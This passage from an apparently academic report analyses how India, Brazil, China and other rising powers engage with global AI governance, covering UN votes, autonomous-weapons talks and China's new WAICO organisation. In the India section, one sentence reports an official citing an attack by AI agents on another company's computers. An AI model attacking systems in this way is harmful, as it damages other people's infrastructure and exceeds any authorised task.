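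In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The resolution created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The speeches are more informative than the result. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 (G77) and China, the main bloc of developing countries. He warned members not to mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" for a retreat on capacity-building and meaningful participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's representative said the European Union had wanted a scientifically independent panel and a Dialogue that included more than governments.

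### The panel and the Russian draft

The first recorded vote on these bodies came on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's experts. The United States requested the vote, and its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

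China voted in favour, along with many developing countries, as Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reported, and asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". None of the other seven rising powers opposed the list or abstained, but 72 members did not vote, so some of the seven may not have voted. South Africa, Türkiye and the UAE had an extra reason to approve. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026) reports that the panel includes experts from all three, although they serve in a personal capacity.

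In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on support for the panel and the Dialogue by a much closer vote of 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian news agency TASS reports 42. Brazil, India and China voted in favour. In the draft, the committee affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and, according to Vedomosti, warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise the technology.

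Opponents gave several reasons:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that Russia was trying to influence a separate review of UN digital policy before governments had discussed it.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates they had already given the two bodies.

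When the same forum considered the same subject in August 2025, nobody asked for a vote. This time the sponsor and the wording were different, and the members split. India and Brazil were evidently willing to support a Russian text that most Western governments opposed. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that most delegations had rejected the opponents' arguments. The 79 states that voted in favour cast 58% of the votes for or against, but they make up only 41% of the UN's members.

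### Military AI and autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has taken recorded votes on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, and on military AI, a broader category that includes, for example, software that helps commanders plan. Austria put forward the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons with 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

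The 2024 votes in the table come from two UN General Assembly roll calls, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). For December 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists only the states that opposed the two texts or abstained, so a state in neither group appears as "yes or absent". Only 16 members were absent from each vote, so most of these entries are probably yes votes. India's explanations confirm that it voted yes in committee.

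| | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2024 | Military AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For, against, abstaining** | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 | 159, 2, 5 | 167, 5, 5 |
| **China** | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Yes or absent |
| **India** | Abstained | Yes (committee) | Yes | Yes (committee) |
| **Brazil** | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |
| **South Africa** | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |
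| **Indonesia** | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |
| **Türkiye** | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Yes or absent |
| **Saudi Arabia** | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| **UAE** | Yes | Yes or absent | Did not vote | Yes or absent |

None of the eight voted against any of these texts. They split on autonomous weapons, where the Assembly was moving towards rules for particular systems, but mostly agreed on military AI, where it was asking for further discussion. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the states abstaining in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. Saudi Arabia abstained all four times.

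On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons, 5 voted against it, and 9, including China and Saudi Arabia, abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. This was probably the committee vote, since the full General Assembly usually votes on such texts in December.

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a further resolution, on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It demanded that humans keep control of these systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, all nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council, were among the nine opponents. China, India and the other rising powers did not vote against it.

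The United States changed its votes more sharply than any of the eight. It supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2024 and opposed both in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the 2025 votes with Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The forum was the same in both years, so the reversal suggests that a new government can affect a country's vote more than a new institution does.

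The military AI votes also allow a fairly close comparison between a new forum and an old one, because the Netherlands and South Korea both hosted the first two REAIM summits and sponsored the UN texts. China and India declined to endorse the Seoul summit's Blueprint in September 2024, then voted for the two countries' UN resolution that December. Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia also voted for the resolution, though none of the three appears on REAIM's published lists of endorsers.

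Like few others in this field, the comparison holds the subject and the sponsors constant, but not what governments were asked to promise. The Blueprint's requests went much further than those of the Assembly, whose main practical decision in 2025 was to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. A government that wanted to avoid commitments would have preferred the UN text whichever forum had produced it. The two forums also differ in membership, so even if the forum mattered, its age may not have been the reason.

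### India's case for the weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding. India wants the subject to stay in the CCW and not move to the General Assembly, which is also an existing forum.

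Its diplomats argued when they abstained in 2024 that the expert group was already dealing with the full range of concerns, and that a second process would duplicate its work and costs. They said governments still had to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and that bringing in disputed concepts would make that harder. They also called the CCW the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives".

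India's votes follow this argument closely. It opposed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It abstained on the 2024 resolution, which created talks in New York that would include all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). It voted for the 2025 resolution, which asked the CCW's parties to complete their draft with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India thanks the sponsors for accommodating India's concerns and repeats that the CCW is the appropriate forum.

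India had concerns beyond the choice of forum. In 2024 it voted against or abstained on four paragraphs, two of them about references to human rights law, criminal law and contested concepts. In 2025 it abstained on only one, about human rights law. The sponsors had therefore made concessions to India on substance as well as venue, and India did not say in its explanation which mattered most. China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye still abstained after the work had returned to the CCW, so dislike of the New York talks cannot fully explain their votes.

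A respectable argument for India's preference is that the CCW's parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries that do not build advanced autonomous weapons. But about a third of the UN's members do not belong to the CCW, and its consensus rule gives each major military power a veto, which a wary state will value, according to bargaining theory. India asks for consensus on other weapons too. In its 2024 explanations, it wanted rules on space weapons to come from the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, and any study of nuclear-weapon-free zones to proceed by consensus.

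Brazil wants a different result from the same forum. In September 2025 it spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations "within the CCW". More than 70 states supported that position a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts then agreed on a text in September 2026, though the head of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it (Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*).

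The parties met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with it. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules, while the United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding text. They agreed to work on "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). "Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador. A government that insisted on the CCW because it feared constraint would have hoped for roughly this outcome. That does not prove India had this motive, since Brazil also insisted on the CCW and was disappointed.

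### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Global Dialogue's first session in July 2026, which brought all member states together with companies, researchers and campaigners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

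This ranking is some of the clearest evidence of what governments want from a UN process on AI, but it combines their answers, so it cannot show how India's priorities differ from Germany's. It also shows only relative priorities, and a government that puts capacity-building first may still care about safety. The overall result is unsurprising because most UN members are developing countries that do not train the most advanced models.

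The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. Sending a working-level official let it follow the discussion without giving much standing to a process it had called an overreach. This makes the Dialogue less valuable to a rising power that wants recognition from the leading states.

At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The panel's co-chairs had declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Governments have an equal right to attend, but when Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November,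 it pointed out that nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part.

### Joint statements by BRICS and the G77

The BRICS leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for governance centred on the UN, respect for national laws and sovereignty, and better access to AI for developing countries. They also asked for fair payment to the owners of content that AI companies use. South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, lists eleven BRICS members in a 2026 policy brief, including all the rising powers considered here except Türkiye.

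A joint statement, like a resolution adopted without a vote, doesn't show where states disagree. The eleven states on that list had split in a vote on autonomous weapons seven months before the Rio summit. Six voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China, India, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. They could agree that the UN should be central partly because that wording leaves open which UN body would decide, what it would decide and by what procedure.

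The G77 has 134 members, including India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China works with the group, and Türkiye is outside it. The group wants a state-led process in which developing countries participate fully in writing the rules. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, the Group of 77 (2026) said that it had always asked for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection with regional diversity. India aligned itself with the group in June 2026. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), said that the panel's work must remain "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States".

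The EU put more weight on the panel's independence and on a Dialogue with many kinds of participants. In Geneva, companies, researchers and campaigners mostly pulled the agenda towards safety, whereas capacity-building would have come first if only governments had set the priorities. A process led by states would also give the G77 a majority of the seats and leave American AI companies without any.

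### Principle, or numbers and procedure?

Rising powers often say that AI rules should come from the UN because it is the only body that represents everyone. Sceptics answer that these governments favour the UN because developing countries can win votes there and because its consensus bodies let them block what they dislike. Either motive would usually lead a government to support the UN, but the two would lead to different choices when universal participation works against its interests. A government acting on principle should still want every state to take part, while one that values the UN for its votes and procedures should look for a smaller body or a veto.

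India's record on autonomous weapons counts against the principle of universality as the main explanation for its choice of forum. The New York talks would have been the most universal forum available, but India preferred a treaty body with fewer members and a consensus rule. On civilian AI, where it expected to be in the majority, it was content for a committee to approve the Russian draft over 57 objections. India could reply that rules on weapons need the consent of the states that own them, while a text on development needs no such consent. That is reasonable, but it means that India's choice depends more on the subject than on universality.

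China's position is harder to judge. It says it would accept a binding instrument on autonomous weapons once conditions have matured, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity. China has also founded WAICO, which it presents as supporting the UN.

Brazil comes closest to the principled position. It voted for the New York talks in 2024, has called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and kept working through the CCW when other countries blocked those negotiations. But its principles also match its interests, since it would probably gain from limits on other countries' weapons. Brazil also cooperates outside the UN. In June 2026, Brazil and India joined discussions at the G7 summit in Évian as partner countries, although neither can lead the G7.

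The South Centre brief suggests a third possibility, as it seems to give more weight to developing countries' influence than to whether a forum belongs to the UN. It criticises the spread of AI forums for marginalising developing countries and calls the UN's Global Digital Compact the most viable way forward. Yet it praises the New Delhi summit, which India hosted outside the UN, for putting those countries' needs at the centre.

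The numerical advantage is also smaller than the G77's membership suggests. The Russian draft won 79 votes, far fewer than the group's 134 members could have provided, and Zambia, which leads China's group of friends on capacity-building, did not support it. Even a majority large enough to pass a resolution cannot make the United States send a minister or oblige the companies that train the leading models to share computing power. Rising powers therefore have a practical reason to praise the UN while keeping their places in other forums.

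A better test would be for a UN majority to call on a rising power to accept a significant burden on its civilian AI, such as outside inspection of the models India is building. If India accepted the result because every state had taken part, that would be real evidence of principle as a motive. The Russian draft, which goes to the full Assembly in December 2026, contains no such request.

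## China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China also works outside the UN. Its government has proposed its own AI institutions since 2023, and in July 2026 it founded one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is a useful contrast to the AI summits because a non-Western government designed it and offered other states founding membership.

### From guest to founder

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC highlights two of its principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and AI as a global public good, developed under the UN so that poorer countries can catch up. About two weeks later, Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit at the British government's invitation and endorsed its declaration.

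The network of AI safety institutes that followed did not include China. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its main purpose is to represent China in discussions with foreign safety bodies, and it contributed more to that than to China's capacity to test models.

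Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also presented a thirteen-point action plan that called the UN the "main channel" for global AI rules. According to Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), Chinese AI diplomacy had mostly meant exporting networks and surveillance equipment, along with their technical standards, but officials were now also trying to shape international rules. Basu thinks American policy helped them, because the Trump administration's AI plan offered other governments little beyond opposition to Chinese influence, and at the start of 2026 the United States left two international groups that dealt with online freedom and cyber skills.

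For almost a year the proposal had a host city and a purpose but no published rules. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that preparations were speeding up and that all parties were welcome (Zhao 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). A month later he signed the agreement with representatives of 28 other states.

### The founding agreement

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Its four purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, widen cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy systems.

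Membership is open to any state, and the agreement sets no criteria, but the Council, in which all members sit, must approve each application. Unlike GPAI, the organization does not require every existing member to agree. If the Council's ordinary voting rule covers admissions, Pakistan could not keep India out on its own.

The Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Members elect a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not specify the chair's powers. SESEC adds that the Council may admit states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. On paper this is fairly open leadership in Mukherjee's sense, since Magliveras mentions no permanent seat or veto for China. Much will depend on who runs the Secretariat in Shanghai, which neither Magliveras nor SESEC specifies.

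A meeting needs two-thirds of all members to be present. Members first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The table shows the fewest votes that could carry a decision if only the minimum number of members attended and all of them voted.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 2 | 2 | 67% |
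| **29** | 20 | 14 | 48% |
| **38** | 26 | 18 | 47% |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures of 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. He seems to reach 13 by not rounding the quorum up to a whole number of states. One vote out of two is only half, so it would suffice only if the other member abstained. By either calculation, fewer than half the members could outvote the rest at the organisation's present size. A government that values a veto, as India does in talks on autonomous weapons, would not have one in this organisation.

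Members pay annual contributions based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and one more for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn money from cooperative projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund WAICO if enough members agreed.

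The agreement requires very little on safety. Magliveras describes no clause that obliges a member to test a model, report an accident or restrain a developer. The firm duties in his account are to pay contributions and to give at least a year's notice before leaving. He does suggest that WAICO might one day produce binding principles without a new treaty. If the Council has that power, members could later be bound by principles they dislike, so a cautious government might hesitate to join even though the present text imposes few obligations.

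The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the Russian news site Vesti reported Russia's acceptance on 18 November. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, dates the entry into force to 26 November, the day the Russian decree took effect, but names no third ratifying state. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, nevertheless expected the governing board to hold its first meeting in mid-December, according to the Syrian news agency SANA.

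### A map of fifteen institutions

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to locate WAICO among other AI institutions. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Rio de Janeiro. They chose fifteen prominent texts and bodies and judged from public documents how strongly each emphasises several families of principles, with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each family. Five of these scores make up an index:

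*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

A text scores −2 if it mentions only rights and safety, and +3 if it mentions only the other three. Two separate scales measure breadth of membership, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state, and emphasis on closing the global divide, from 0 to 2. These are ten of the fifteen results.

| Institution or text | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Emphasis on the divide |
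|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WAICO, as proposed** | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| **BRICS statement** | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| **China's 2023 initiative** | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| **African Union strategy** | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| **UNESCO Recommendation** | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| **UN panel and Dialogue** | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| **Bletchley summit** | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
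| **GPAI** | Values test | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Values test | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **EU AI Act** | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine openness to all countries with a focus on sovereignty and development. They infer that WAICO fills a gap left by established organisations, and that this gap best explains why China created it.

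The broad pattern is believable. None of the eight Western-led texts and bodies in the full set gets the top score for development, while six of the other seven do. But the claim that WAICO's position was empty depends on where the Chinese corner begins. UNESCO's Recommendation is also open to all, has the same top score for development and is on the positive side of the index. It falls outside the corner only if the corner begins somewhere above +1. It is half a point from China's 2023 initiative, and rating the emphasis on a single principle as "some" instead of "full" moves a text that far.

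Zero is also not a neutral point on this index, because three scores raise the total and only two lower it. A text with full marks on all five would score +1. One with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness *and* safety, but none for rights, would score +2, which is what WAICO received. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an institution neglects safety, although the two ends of the scale might suggest otherwise.

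The study acknowledges several limits. It did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores. Its two axes come from theory rather than the data, and its fifteen cases come from a field of more than a hundred bodies. It also coded WAICO from speeches and plans, which tend to be broader than the negotiated texts of competing bodies.

The study gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for formal organisation, with one point available for each of a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. That score went out of date within weeks, because the July agreement provides for all five, at least on paper. This would raise WAICO's score to 5, the same as the EU AI Act's.

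### Three predictions and 37 members

Before WAICO had members, Guey and colleagues predicted that it would attract mainly developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, impose no political conditions on entry, and share few members with GPAI.

SESEC lists 37 members in the summer of 2026: the 29 original signatories and eight that signed later. Five of the eight (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed together on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC counts 16 members in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7, the European Union or NATO, so the first prediction holds. The agreement confirms the second, though this was a safe prediction because China had publicly promised the same thing for a year.

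When GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, its 44 members were the 38 OECD countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Three of these countries, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, have joined WAICO, making up 8% of its 37 members. A random draw of 37 UN members would include about eight GPAI countries, so the third prediction also holds.

Guey and colleagues attribute the small overlap between GPAI and WAICO to states choosing opposing sides, but the overlap is small only because no OECD country joined WAICO. Half of GPAI's six non-OECD members signed up for WAICO, compared with about a quarter of all non-OECD countries. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that belonging to GPAI discourages a developing country from joining WAICO.

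Georgia and Kenya provide further evidence of this. Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, which Guey and colleagues classify as having a values test. Pakistan, Kenya and Senegal also endorsed the 2026 REAIM text on military AI.

Membership has changed little since the summer. Xinhua reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 9 November that the organization had 38 founding members and invited more countries to join. The report did not name the newest members. Dar told Pakistan's senate that about 50 states had joined. China's figure is safer to use because its government keeps the official copy of the agreement and receives the signatures, while Dar may have included countries that had only said they would sign.

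### Who joined and who did not

Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia signed on the first day. India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Türkiye and Egypt were not on the summer list, though one of them could be the unnamed thirty-eighth member. China invited every country, so a country's absence is unlikely to mean that China excluded it, unlike at some Western-led meetings.

South Africa's signature is surprising because it had endorsed none of the civilian or military texts for which organisers published full lists of endorsers, yet this agreement brings annual fees and requires ratification. Its absence from the earlier lists was therefore not due to a general reluctance to make formal commitments on AI.

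BRICS is a closer comparison. Of the eleven members listed in South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), seven joined WAICO: Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE did not, although BRICS leaders had issued a joint statement on AI a year earlier with the same orientation score as WAICO (+2.0). If the scores are roughly right, the agenda does not explain why these four governments didn't join. They may have disliked Chinese leadership or the formality of membership, or seen no need to hurry. WAICO was also the newer forum, but it differed from BRICS in so many other ways that its newness can't explain much.

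A government's general attitude to AI does not predict its choice well either. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai sorts countries of the global South into four types. Its examples of "sovereignty-shaping" states, which seek control over their own technology and rules, are India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but only Brazil is on the summer list.

Geography predicts membership rather better. Eight of the fourteen countries that border China joined, as did seven of ASEAN's eleven members, compared with roughly a quarter of African states. Neighbours tend to trade more with China and depend more on its goodwill, and the membership list doesn't show how far these pressures, rather than a real interest in AI cooperation, led them to join.

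Governments that joined have mostly given broad reasons. Ethiopia's technology ministry cited its commitment to AI and digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Iranian officials were more specific at a first WAICO summit in Beijing, where they asked for affordable computing power and models and complained of "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also proposed a department for AI ethics and called for action against military AI, which lies outside the organisation's civilian mandate.

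### Basu's judgement two months early

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI or backed the institutions it proposed, even where they used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars. His claim about institutional backing became outdated two months later, when 28 governments besides China's, most of them from developing countries, signed the WAICO agreement.

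His wider prediction has proved more accurate. He expected developing countries to deal with China, the United States and Europe at the same time rather than adopt the Chinese view of AI wholesale, and Brazil, Senegal and Kenya have done roughly that.

Support for China's projects also shrinks as they require more commitment. About 80 states belong to China's UN group of friends on capacity-building. More than 100 sent representatives to the conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, but only 38 have become members of WAICO. By late November, only China's and Russia's ratification or acceptance had been reported. Ratification takes time, so four months is too short to conclude that the others are reluctant.

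SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and population. More than two in five of those people live in China.

### Rival, complement, caucus or vehicle for standards

Observers disagree about WAICO's purpose, and some call it a rival to the Western clubs. Guey and colleagues interpret it as competitive regime creation and consider it well placed to compete because it has no values test. WAICO and GPAI share members, however, which weakens this reading. Magliveras mentions no clause that stops a member from belonging to both, and WAICO does GPAI limited harm if it takes no members away. It could do more harm later by giving Brazil or Senegal better options outside GPAI.

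Chinese officials prefer to call WAICO a complement to the UN, and the agreement lists convergence with UN work among its functions. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), however, describes an attempt to shape global rules outside the UN, and Magliveras thinks newcomers will try to usurp a role that the UN has failed to fill. For now WAICO and the UN hardly compete, because the UN's Global Dialogue can discuss rules but has no means of running training programmes or matching buyers with suppliers, which WAICO intends to do.

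Guey and colleagues favour a third reading, in which WAICO is a caucus where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. Basu expected much the same, with China as the organiser. But developing countries already have a caucus in the G77, and WAICO's members did not all vote the same way in the first recorded UN vote on AI governance after the signing, on the Russian draft in November. China and Brazil supported the draft, while Zambia, a founding member, abstained. This is weak evidence, because it is a single vote four months after WAICO began, and its Council had probably not met. Later votes will be a fair test, because if WAICO works as a caucus, its members should vote together more often than they did before they joined.

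The last reading is that WAICO will spread Chinese technical standards. Standards cover matters such as how data centres connect, how developers label data and how buyers check a model. A country that builds its first systems to one set of standards finds it costly to switch, so companies that already meet those standards have an advantage in later sales. Aligning standards is one of WAICO's functions, and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists it first. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards by default. Basu adds that a Chinese language model may still censor subjects such as the right to protest when it runs in other countries.

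Under the voting rule, China could lose a vote on any standard. But most members have little AI industry and few engineers to draft alternatives, so they may accept a Chinese proposal for lack of another. Brazil, Russia and Malaysia are better placed than most to object. Whether they propose their own drafts, and whether the Council ever adopts one over Chinese objections, would be better evidence of China's influence than the text of the agreement.

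These four accounts are compatible, and a government may join for one reason while China has another. A Zambian health ministry that wants trained staff, for example, may not care whether the arrangement also helps Chinese exporters. But the benefits offered so far are modest. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, China Economic Review reports. Shared equally among the G77's 134 members, that would be seven or eight places per country each year.

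### Talks with Washington

At the Shanghai conference, Xi presented WAICO as a response to calls from the global South, and Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". Ten weeks later, Xi and President Trump agreed in Washington to set up a bilateral channel for AI safety and incidents.

They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke, writing the following month, Trump said afterwards that both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this promise.

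India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia did not take part in either meeting. Through WAICO in Shanghai, China's partners can vote on training, standards and the budget for civilian AI. But the Chinese and American governments are discussing the most important limits on the strongest models and on their own military AI with each other, and founding membership of WAICO does not bring a state closer to joining those talks.

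There is a good argument for private talks between the United States and China. Their companies build most of the leading models, and two governments can set up an emergency line much faster than 193 can. Other countries would benefit too if the line prevented an accident. India welcomed the nuclear test ban that the great powers had largely settled among themselves, though it refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Washington and Beijing move from an emergency line to rules for everyone's models, rising powers will have precedents for both accepting and rejecting those rules.

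China's two roles complement each other, since the channel with Washington gives it recognition from the other leading AI power and WAICO gives it followers. WAICO's other members may be less comfortable with the combination. Nothing in the public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that Xi raised WAICO's concerns or promised to report back to its members. China's claim to speak for the global South would have some substance if it brought a draft agreement with the United States before the WAICO Council and changed it at the members' request.

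## Case studies of India, Brazil and other rising powers

Membership lists and vote counts record what a government did but not why. Case studies and interviews can add the reasons officials gave and the order of events. The order is often more useful than the reasons, because an event that came after a decision cannot have caused it.

Officials tailor their stated reasons to their audience, and a diplomat at the UN would probably praise multilateralism whether or not they believed in it. A stated reason deserves more weight if it is specific or correctly predicts what the government does later. For some decisions, including India's absence from WAICO, most of the published reasons come from commentators, not the government.

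### India as a host and a guest

India's foreign ministry called the UN's Global Dialogue a "unique opportunity to advance international governance of artificial intelligence" (ANI, *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue*, 2026). When the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving 66 international organisations, a ministry spokesman said that India "stands for multilateralism" (Lokmat Times, *India stands for multilateralism, believes global issues need consultative, collaborative action*, 2026).

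One of those 66 organisations was the International Solar Alliance, which grew out of the 2015 Paris climate conference, has 125 members and is led by India and France. The spokesman said India would keep working for the alliance's goals without the United States. India evidently has no objection to a new institution that it helps to lead, and it does not automatically follow the United States out of one. But solar power is an easier subject than AI safety, since nobody was asking India to restrain its companies or its armed forces.

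The AI summits offered India a similar combination of leadership and light duties. Before the New Delhi summit, Indian officials described it as part of an effort to shape global standards, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. A wish to lead explains why India wanted to host, but not why it endorsed the Bletchley text as a guest. Both decisions are explained by how few obligations a voluntary text imposes. India may also have expected other governments to be slower to support its declaration if it had refused theirs.

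Some officials do seem worried about the technology itself, which is a more specific motive than a general belief in cooperation. In the October 2026 speech that Ayush reported, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission pointed to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computers of Hugging Face, another AI platform. He said the mission had 13 projects under way on safe and trusted AI and planned more after formally setting up an AI Safety Institute.

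However, India has been slow to spend its AI budget. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World, reports that the government allocated 20 billion rupees to AI for the year ending in March 2026 but spent only 3.79 billion, less than a fifth. These figures cover all AI spending, so they do not show that safety in particular was neglected, but they do suggest that India's administrative capacity lags behind its ambition to lead.

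### Why India declined the military texts

The best official evidence of India's views on military AI is its explanations of its UN votes. In them, India rejected references to human rights law in armed conflict and asked to keep autonomous weapons in a forum that decides by consensus. The explanations concern UN resolutions, but it is reasonable to infer that India has similar objections to the REAIM summits, because the subject is the same and the summits also ask armed forces to accept principles that India did not write.

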